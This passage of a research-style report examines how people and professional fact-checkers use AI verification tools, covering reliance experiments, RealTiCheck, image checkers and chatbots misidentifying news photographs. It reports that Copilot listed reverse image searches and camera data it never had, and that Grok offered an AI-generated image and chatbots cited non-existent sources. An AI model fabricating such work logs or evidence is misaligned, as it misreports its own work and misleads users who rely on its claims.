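In Sun's thesis, people accepted the verdict in 50% of the decisions in which they said they had used the evidence and 64% of those in which they hadn't. This suggests that the evidence made people more cautious, but because the comparison combines right and wrong verdicts, it can't show whether people became better at telling them apart or accepted fewer of both. People who already doubted a verdict may also have been more likely to consult the evidence.

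After the last claim, to measure their trust in the system, participants rated their agreement with ten statements, such as that the system was competent and that they would feel comfortable acting on its information. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43) and its evidence less (−0.29). The second relationship is weak, as trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how often people used the evidence.

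This fits the idea that part of trusting someone is no longer monitoring them. But people rated their trust after seeing all eight claims, so reading the documents closely may instead have lowered their trust by showing them that the system was often wrong.

Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation between trust and acceptance of the verdicts in each of the three groups. These can't all be right if the overall correlation is 0.43, because average trust and acceptance hardly differed between the groups. The three figures average −0.29, so they are probably correlations between trust and the use of evidence instead.

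The screen did not show publishers' names or anything else that identified the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of reliability, particularly numbers. One wrote that they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". A display that hides where evidence comes from may lead readers to trust a page simply because it contains statistics.

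### Why people opened more than in the 2025 experiment

Kim and colleagues measured the effects of answers, explanations and sources separately. They placed three web links below some of the AI's answers, and people clicked at least one link between 22% and 28% of the time, depending on whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 64%, because Kim and colleagues counted questions on which a person opened any source, while Warren and colleagues counted people who opened every document for every claim. Comparing more similar measures widens the gap.

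| Measure | Links to websites (2025) | Documents inside the page (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People who never opened anything | 189 of 308 (61%) | 3 of 208 (1%) |
| People who opened something every time | 45 of 308 (15%) | At least 64% |

The 2025 figures cover the four questions that came with links, and the 2026 figures cover all eight claims.

The most obvious reason is the difference in effort. A link leads to a whole website, where the reader has to find the relevant passage. The documents in the 2026 experiment were excerpts, some only a sentence or two long, and they opened next to the claim. In the 2025 experiment, people who clicked a link spent 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who didn't.

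Effort can't be the whole reason, however. Opening a document took one click in all three of Warren and colleagues' groups, yet people who got no explanation were much more likely to open everything. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so this difference shows that people also look at evidence more when the system explains less.

How often people check sources also depends on the setting. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls. When ChatGPT provided sources, participants checked them 63.8% of the time, even though the sources were ordinary links. They may have been more careful because a researcher was watching, or because many of them had just asked ChatGPT for the sources.

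The wording of the 2026 task probably also encouraged checking. Participants had to decide whether a verdict was good enough to publish, whereas those in the 2025 experiment answered trivia questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. But in early tests of the 2026 task, people read the documents closely even when asked only whether a claim was true, so the researchers changed the wording to draw attention back to the system. The wording may have mattered less than the documents' position on the page, although five people are too few to be sure.

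The time limit probably had little effect. Eight claims at five minutes each would take 40 minutes, but the average participant finished the whole session in about 30, including the instructions and questionnaire. If anything, the limit may have led participants to think that a few minutes of reading was normal. It also discouraged them from searching elsewhere, so the two documents were the obvious place to look.

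Hiding the publishers' names could have led people to open more sources because they had no other way to judge the evidence. In the 2025 experiment, participants could see a web address from a government agency or a well-known statistics site without clicking, and they wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Readers who recognise a publisher may feel no need to open the page, so adding names to Warren and colleagues' display might lead people to open fewer sources, even though fact-checkers want the names.

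The two experiments differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Researchers could find out by giving people the same excerpts and changing one feature at a time, for example by putting the excerpts behind links for half of the participants.

Getting people to open sources more often would help only if they then caught more errors. When people in the 2025 experiment clicked a source beside a wrong answer, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't click. People who clicked still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases, even though the sources were generally accurate.

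### What these rates would mean for a more accurate system

Half of the verdicts in the 2026 experiment were wrong. A system that people would choose to use should be right much more often. If *a* is the system's accuracy, *O* the overreliance rate and *U* the underreliance rate, then

share of accepted verdicts that are right = *a*(1 − *U*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)*O*].

In the experiment, people accepted 73.44% of right verdicts and 35.70% of wrong ones. If a system were right on 900 of 1,000 claims, people accepting verdicts at those rates would accept about 661 right verdicts and 36 wrong ones, so 94.9% of the accepted verdicts would be right. They would send the other 239 right verdicts and 64 wrong ones for more research.

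The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, again for 1,000 claims.

| System's accuracy | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts sent for research | Wrong verdicts sent for research | Share of accepted verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 367 | 179 | 133 | 321 | 67.3% |
| 90% | 661 | 36 | 239 | 64 | 94.9% |
| 99% | 727 | 4 | 263 | 6 | 99.5% |

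Accepting every verdict from the 90% accurate system would let through 100 errors. If readers checked the evidence, this would fall to 36, but someone would have to investigate 303 claims, 239 of which the system had already judged correctly. At half an hour each, that would take about 150 hours. Investigating 303 claims picked at random would find only about 30 errors, roughly half as many as investigating the ones readers chose.

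The improvement from 90% to 94.9% is smaller than one might expect from the experiment's acceptance rates, because most of the accepted verdicts would have been right anyway. Whether the improvement is worth 150 hours depends on how much harm a published error would do. A newsroom might spend that time, but a person scrolling through social media would not.

The acceptance rates might also change when errors are rare. With a system that is 99% accurate, people would investigate 269 claims to find about six errors. After a few dozen investigations that found no error, they would have good reason to accept more verdicts, including wrong ones. Suppose that users of the 90% accurate system came to accept 95% of right verdicts and 70% of wrong ones. They would investigate only 45 right verdicts, but would accept 70 wrong ones instead of 36. Kim and colleagues also used an AI that was wrong half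 the time, and left the effect of other accuracy levels to future work.

A more accurate system would probably make different errors. It would be less likely to misread a document that plainly contradicts its verdict, as this system did with the other captains' armbands. More of its mistakes would come from misleading or missing evidence, as in CCN's mistake about One Direction, where everything shown to the reader agreed with the wrong verdict. Readers would then accept a larger share of the errors, even if they checked as carefully as before.

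The rates are also uncertain because they come from only four right and four wrong verdicts. With 208 participants, each rate rests on 832 decisions, which gives a good estimate of how people responded to these claims but a much weaker one of how they would respond to others. Two of the wrong verdicts endorsed claims about "all" tea bags and the "only" captain, and such sweeping statements may invite doubt. Warren and colleagues don't report acceptance rates for individual claims, so readers can't tell how much one unusual claim affected the averages.

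### The missing group without evidence

Everyone in the experiment could open the evidence, so the results don't show what difference it made. Warren and colleagues write that access to evidence "enabled participants to evaluate AI content successfully", but people might have rejected many of the wrong verdicts without it, using their own knowledge, the certainty score or a suspicion of sweeping claims.

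Sun acknowledges that the design doesn't isolate how useful each type of explanation is on its own, and that having the evidence available may have hidden differences between the types. In the 2023 experiment, where one group had only an explanation, the effect on overreliance was large.

Kim and colleagues did include answers without sources, so their finding that sources reduced overreliance is better evidence. But their sources were links that people usually ignored, and showing the source text on the page might have a larger effect.

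A direct test would show the same eight verdicts to two randomly assigned groups and give the documents to only one. Based on Sun's figures, about 125 people per group should give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in overreliance, so the experiment would need only slightly more participants in total than Warren and colleagues recruited.

None of the claims or documents in the 2026 experiment included images. With an image-text claim, the reader may also have to compare two photographs, and a similar photograph of a different event may look like confirmation. DEFAME treated such a photograph as confirmation in the officers' spouses' club example. Repeating the experiment with image-text claims would require showing the claim's photograph beside the retrieved one, and including both true copies and misleading lookalikes among the retrieved photographs.

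## How professional fact-checkers and the public use these tools

Fact-checkers often have to judge a claim within hours, before anyone else has published an answer. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) presents RealTiCheck, a tool for checking such claims, and compares its verdicts with those of seven professionals. RealTiCheck handles only text, so its results don't show how well a similar tool would judge a photograph and its caption.

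### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

RealTiCheck combines a language model with web search. Homeland Security Newswire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, a reprint of a university press release, describes the tool's main steps.

1. The user chooses which news organisations the tool may search.
2. The language model writes five questions that challenge the claim.
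3. The tool takes the top ten results for each question, or up to 50 per claim.
4. It splits the results into passages and looks for evidence about the claim in each one.
5. It combines the passages into one of two verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, or it doesn't.

In the last step, the tool labels a claim "supported" if the share of relevant passages that support it reaches a set threshold. If eight of 20 relevant passages (40%) support a claim, the verdict is "supported" with a threshold of 25% and "not supported" with one of 75%. A majority vote would also reject the claim, but Arya and colleagues found that majority voting often did worse than other thresholds. This may be because the questions challenge the claim, so many of the passages retrieved with them won't support it even when it is true.

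On existing test sets, limiting the evidence to mainstream news raised the tool's macro-F1 (its average F1 across the two verdicts) by 5.9%. Keeping only relevant documents raised it by 14.7%, and doing both raised it by 19.1%. The full tool scored 0.81 out of 1.

In the trial, the seven professionals checked 174 claims over six days. The claims were in English, came from mainstream news sites and were less than 24 hours old. With the 75% threshold, the professionals agreed with 88% of the tool's "supported" verdicts (a precision of 0.88). With the 25% threshold, its F1 for supported claims was 0.83. On claims where the professionals were unanimous, its F1 reached 0.87, so some of its disagreements with them were probably on claims that also divided the professionals.

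According to the press release, the tool agreed with the fact-checkers 87% of the time. This may be a misreading of its F1 score of 0.87, which is not a rate of agreement. If the fact-checkers judge 70 of 100 claims supported, and the tool also labels 70 supported but gets nine of them wrong, its F1 is about 0.87 but it agrees with them on only 82 claims. If they judge 30 supported, and the tool labels 30 supported but gets four of them wrong, its F1 is again about 0.87 but it agrees with them on 92.

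The mix of claims also affects how impressive these scores are. If *p* is the share of claims that the professionals judged supported, a program that always answered "supported" would have an F1 for that verdict of

2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*).

Labeling every claim as supported gives an F1 score of 0.83 when 71% of the claims are supported and 0.87 when 77% are. Claims from mainstream news sites could easily be true that often. Matching the precision of 0.88 this way is harder, because 88% of the claims would have to be supported.

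Arya and colleagues report that the professionals in the trial checked the claims themselves, but according to the press release, they reviewed the tool's verdicts. If they worked independently, the trial measures the tool's accuracy but can't show whether professionals would catch its errors by reading its evidence. If they saw the verdicts first, some of their agreement with the tool could come from relying on it too much.

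A verdict of "not supported" doesn't mean that a claim is false. Deepak Kumar, the paper's senior author, says in the press release, "We are not saying that the claims are true or false." A true claim may lack support on the first day because few reporters have covered it. CCN misjudged the PlayStation caption because it treated missing support as contradiction, and a hurried user of RealTiCheck could do the same.

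The researchers want the tool to handle the easier claims so that professionals can focus on the harder ones. If a newsroom set aside 100 claims that the tool labelled "supported", its own staff would have disagreed with about 12 of those labels. That might still be better than current practice. Arya and colleagues describe fact-checkers choosing claims without formal guidelines, and cite a study in which only 6.5% of the claims checked by Snopes and PolitiFact matched.

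Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a more limited use. The British fact-checking charity's software looks for claims worth checking but doesn't judge whether they are true, so the risk is lower because it can't give a wrong verdict. For *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), Full Fact surveyed 15 organisations before and after they tried the software in Arabic. Thirteen said it made their work significantly faster. Twelve could check speeches live after trying it, including seven that couldn't before. These results come from the software maker's survey of its own users.

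### Two tools for photographs

Image Whisperer, by the journalist Henk van Ess, checks a picture in three ways, according to PetaPixel's *This AI Image Detector Checks a Global Database of Debunked Pictures*. Several detection programs estimate whether AI generated the picture. Four AI models look for visible faults, such as melted faces or inconsistent lighting. A reverse image search then looks for earlier reports that debunked or verified the picture. A language model weighs the results, and the tool shows a colour with a written explanation. Red means AI-generated, orange uncertain, and green likely real. Blue means the picture appears in news sources but reports about it conflict, so a person has to decide.

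None of these colours stands for a genuine photograph with a false caption. Such an image could come back green unless the search finds an earlier debunk, which won't yet exist for a new rumour. Green therefore carries the same risk as the deepfake detector's "real" label. Van Ess calls his creation "a helper tool, not a judge" and warns that it can't guarantee accuracy on any image. PetaPixel's reviewer found that it performed well but gives no figures.

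Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, has built an agent, a program that searches and reasons through many steps without supervision. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes tuning it on a couple of hundred examples and then running it overnight on 82 new photographs from X. The set mixed genuine and fake photographs, some with the right context and some without.

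One post presented two pictures of the wrestler and actor John Cena as evidence that he walked around in a dress. The agent traced the second picture to a photograph that the news site PerthNow published in February 2023, which shows Cena on a film set in Melbourne, wearing a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent's report links to the original and lists details that match in both versions: the paper in his hand, a truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on a wall. A reader can confirm in under a minute that someone added the red dress.

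The evidence is harder to judge in another case, where a post claimed to show the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, although the Xbox version did not reach North American shops until June 2005. These facts count strongly against a 2004 shopping trip, but they don't show that AI made the picture, because a real photograph of two other children in 2005 could include the same green boxes. The report's suggestion that AI made the picture in the post is based on distorted lettering.

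Caulfield had a more direct test because the picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and its partners add to AI-generated images. His agent can't read the watermark, so he checked a couple of the other photographs himself, which he says took thirty seconds. One supposedly showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened. The watermark revealed that someone had used AI to make or edit it, but not which part. Caulfield found this gap in the agent's work easily because he already knew a second method.

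Caulfield, assessing his own tool, calls the 82 checks brilliant and beyond what even one person in a thousand could do. He doesn't say how many verdicts were right or wrong, report any false ones, or explain how he checked them. The examples he published are good, but he chose them. He also says the work still needs human validation. Even if the agent runs overnight, validating 82 checks at five minutes per photograph would take a person almost seven hours.

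### Seven chatbots and ten news photographs

Most people don't have a specialised agent and ask a general chatbot instead. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots in 2025, including two versions of ChatGPT, on ten photographs by professional photojournalists. The researchers asked whether each photograph was real and where it came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, gave the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5, then the newest, got all three right just over a quarter of the time.

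The main cause was that most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and searched for the description. A reverse image search instead compares the picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of pictures in a database. Many photographs can fit one description. A version of ChatGPT mistook a house damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. Grok, the chatbot on X, mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice because someone in the photograph wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

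Every chatbot also labelled at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and one version of ChatGPT did so for six of the ten. GPT-5's stated reason for rejecting a Reuters photograph from Gaza was that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable news outlets or photo agencies, but Reuters had published it. That would have been a fairly good reason if the search had been thorough, but the reader had no way of knowing that it wasn't.

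When researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture in Moscow. Its report listed reverse image searches on three services and a search of US copyright records, but Copilot had not carried out any of them. The report also listed camera data, which did not exist because the researchers had uploaded a screenshot.

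Fact-checkers ask for search logs, which the software can record as each search runs. If a language model writes the log afterwards instead, the log is another explanation that the model can invent, and it may look identical on screen to a recorded log.

The Tow Center researchers caught these errors because they already knew the answers. Someone who didn't know them could have found most of them with a reverse image search, which usually led to news pages with a photo credit. GPT-5 sometimes appeared to run such a search and linked to pages that contained the photograph. Its better results therefore came partly from a better search method, and later models may have improved further.

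### The graves at Minab

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how US strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. An aerial photograph of rows of graves for the dead girls became one of the best-known images of the war. Some people doubted the photograph and asked chatbots about it.

Grok and Google's Gemini both sounded certain when they misidentified a photograph. Gemini placed it in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, after the 2023 earthquake. Grok said it showed Covid burials at a cemetery in Jakarta in July 2021, and added, "Not Minab." The Guardian reported the answers in an article reposted on longform.social.

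Both chatbots offered sources, but either the photograph didn't appear on the linked page or the link led to a news story that didn't exist. According to Независен Весник's *Сликата на гробовите за девојчињата убиени во Минаб е вистинска*, a Macedonian translation of the Guardian's article, researchers confirmed the location by comparing the photograph with satellite images. They also compared it with video and dozens of other pictures taken from slightly different angles, and found no sign of manipulation.

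This case supports part of the argument for inspectability. A reader who knew nothing about Iran could open the links and see that the answers had no support. But confirming that the photograph was genuine required satellite images and people who could interpret them.

Asking Gemini to try again didn't help. Sky TG24's *Strage di bambine in Iran, l'AI non riconosce la foto delle tombe* (2026) reports that when the Guardian objected, Gemini apologised and said the photograph came from Gaza in November 2023. When told that it came from Iran, Gemini placed it first in Tehran during the pandemic and then at an earthquake in southern Iran. A reader who stopped after the first apology would have accepted a second false answer, perhaps more confidently because Gemini seemed to have checked.

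Grok made similar mistakes with video of an attack on an Iranian school. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chandra (2026) found that Grok had given three conflicting origins for the footage, including the aftermath of a 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. A user who asked only once would have seen a single confident answer, without the contradictions that could have warned them.

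A chatbot can also fabricate the evidence it shows. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates misinformation, asked Grok about a video that supposedly showed Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly got the place and date wrong, then offered an AI-generated image to support its answer, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Zougla's *Ανεξέλεγκτη η διάδοση AI περιεχομένου στο X για τον πόλεμο στο Ιράν*. A reader who compares two pictures needs to know that neither is AI-generated. Hagin caught the error because he was already investigating footage from the war.

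### Full Fact's trial in 2026

Journalists report chatbots' failures more than their successes, so these incidents don't show how often chatbots make such mistakes. Full Fact began a more systematic trial in February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, then asked again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in five months.

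Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate for the trial. Its published list contains 33 errors from before publication and six from after, and many entries cover more than one chatbot. Twenty-seven of the 33 earlier errors concern pictures or video. About half of those involve AI-generated or edited material that a chatbot accepted as real, such as an image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight. Most of the others involve genuine footage that a chatbot misidentified. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, appears in seven.

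Some answers came with sources that made the mistake harder to spot. ChatGPT matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. In an answer about the royal family, Gemini linked to real pages, but they were the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact regularly debunks. A reader who opened these links would still have to recognise that the pages were unreliable, because they existed and supported the answer.

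Full Fact's second round of questions shows how much the chatbots depended on fact-checkers. All the chatbots that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article. Grok also corrected its answer about a picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances, and one Gemini model did the same for a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons; both cited Full Fact's work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled real 2020 footage of a market fire as AI-generated, and two other Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission.

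Both Google and OpenAI objected to the test. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. By then, Full Fact may already have published many of the answers. OpenAI also said that the developer channel differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. This matters because a model that can't open a link has to guess what the image shows. Full Fact had already explained that it used the developer channel because nobody outside the companies can tell which version a member of the public is using.

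The trial is therefore good evidence that models available in 2026 still made these errors, but weak evidence about the apps people use. It also can't show whether chatbots have improved since the Tow Center's test, because the questions and the way of asking them were different.

### The same tool in different hands

Professionals also use chatbots to examine photographs, but they look for clues rather than verdicts. Foeke Postma, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, told Columbia Journalism Review that chatbots help him interpret details he might not immediately notice, such as vegetation or building styles. In Bellingcat's own test, some versions of ChatGPT located photographs better than Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. This is most useful for new pictures, which have no earlier copies for a reverse image search to find. Postma checks the chatbot's answer, so a mistake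 wastes a few minutes of his time instead of leaving him with a false belief, as it would someone who took the answer as a verdict.

Caulfield warned in the same article that people without expertise can't tell when a chatbot is doing well and when it is inventing things. Fact-checkers have a routine that doesn't depend on a chatbot. According to KGUN 9's *AI is making fake news harder to spot*, PolitiFact's Loreben Tuquero starts with a reverse image search on frames from a video, and her colleagues also examine the file's metadata. She still sees misrepresented videos more often than AI-generated ones, so searching for the original is a sensible first step.

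People tend to ask chatbots about an event when the least evidence is available. The chatbots answer in seconds, and in experiments people seldom open the links they are given. A user on X got the answer about Peshawar the day after the strikes on Iran, before most fact-checkers could have published anything. A professional can wait until the evidence is good enough or publish only what is certain. RealTiCheck's "not supported" verdict allows for that, but the chatbots in the Minab case gave a definite place and date.

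Professionals can also reach sources that a search doesn't return. When chatbots accepted as genuine an AI-generated photograph with more than a million views, reporters at the news agency AFP traced it to a web developer in the Philippines, who told them he had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator (RNZ, 2025). Full Fact consulted a digital forensics specialist about a fake picture of the Minab burials and found that the account behind the earliest copy had described it as AI-generated. Grok and a Gemini model later accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral, probably the same picture, in Full Fact's trial.

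Better sources could help the public as well. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested chatbots on text claims from PolitiFact and recommends that their web searches prioritize high-quality fact-checks. RealTiCheck also improved when it filtered its sources. But professionals have to write those fact-checks, and The Jakarta Post's *The collapse of trust in facts* (2026) reports that the number of fact-checkers shrank after Meta ended its funding for them in the United States. Arab fact-checkers lost access to Full Fact's software when Google cut its funding in 2025. If chatbots give the right answer mainly after a professional has published it, more of their wrong answers will go uncorrected as the number of professionals falls.

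Responsibility for mistakes is also clearer in a newsroom. A fact-checker who relies on a bad verdict publishes it under their own name and has to correct it. In August 2025, Grok wrongly said that a photograph of a girl pleading for food was taken in Iraq in 2014. Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press had taken it in Gaza in 2025. Social media users repeated Grok's claim as fact, and the Australian agency AAP corrected it in Dirga (2025), *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. Grok's verdict had become evidence for a false claim, and people who had never used Grok could come across it without any of the sources.
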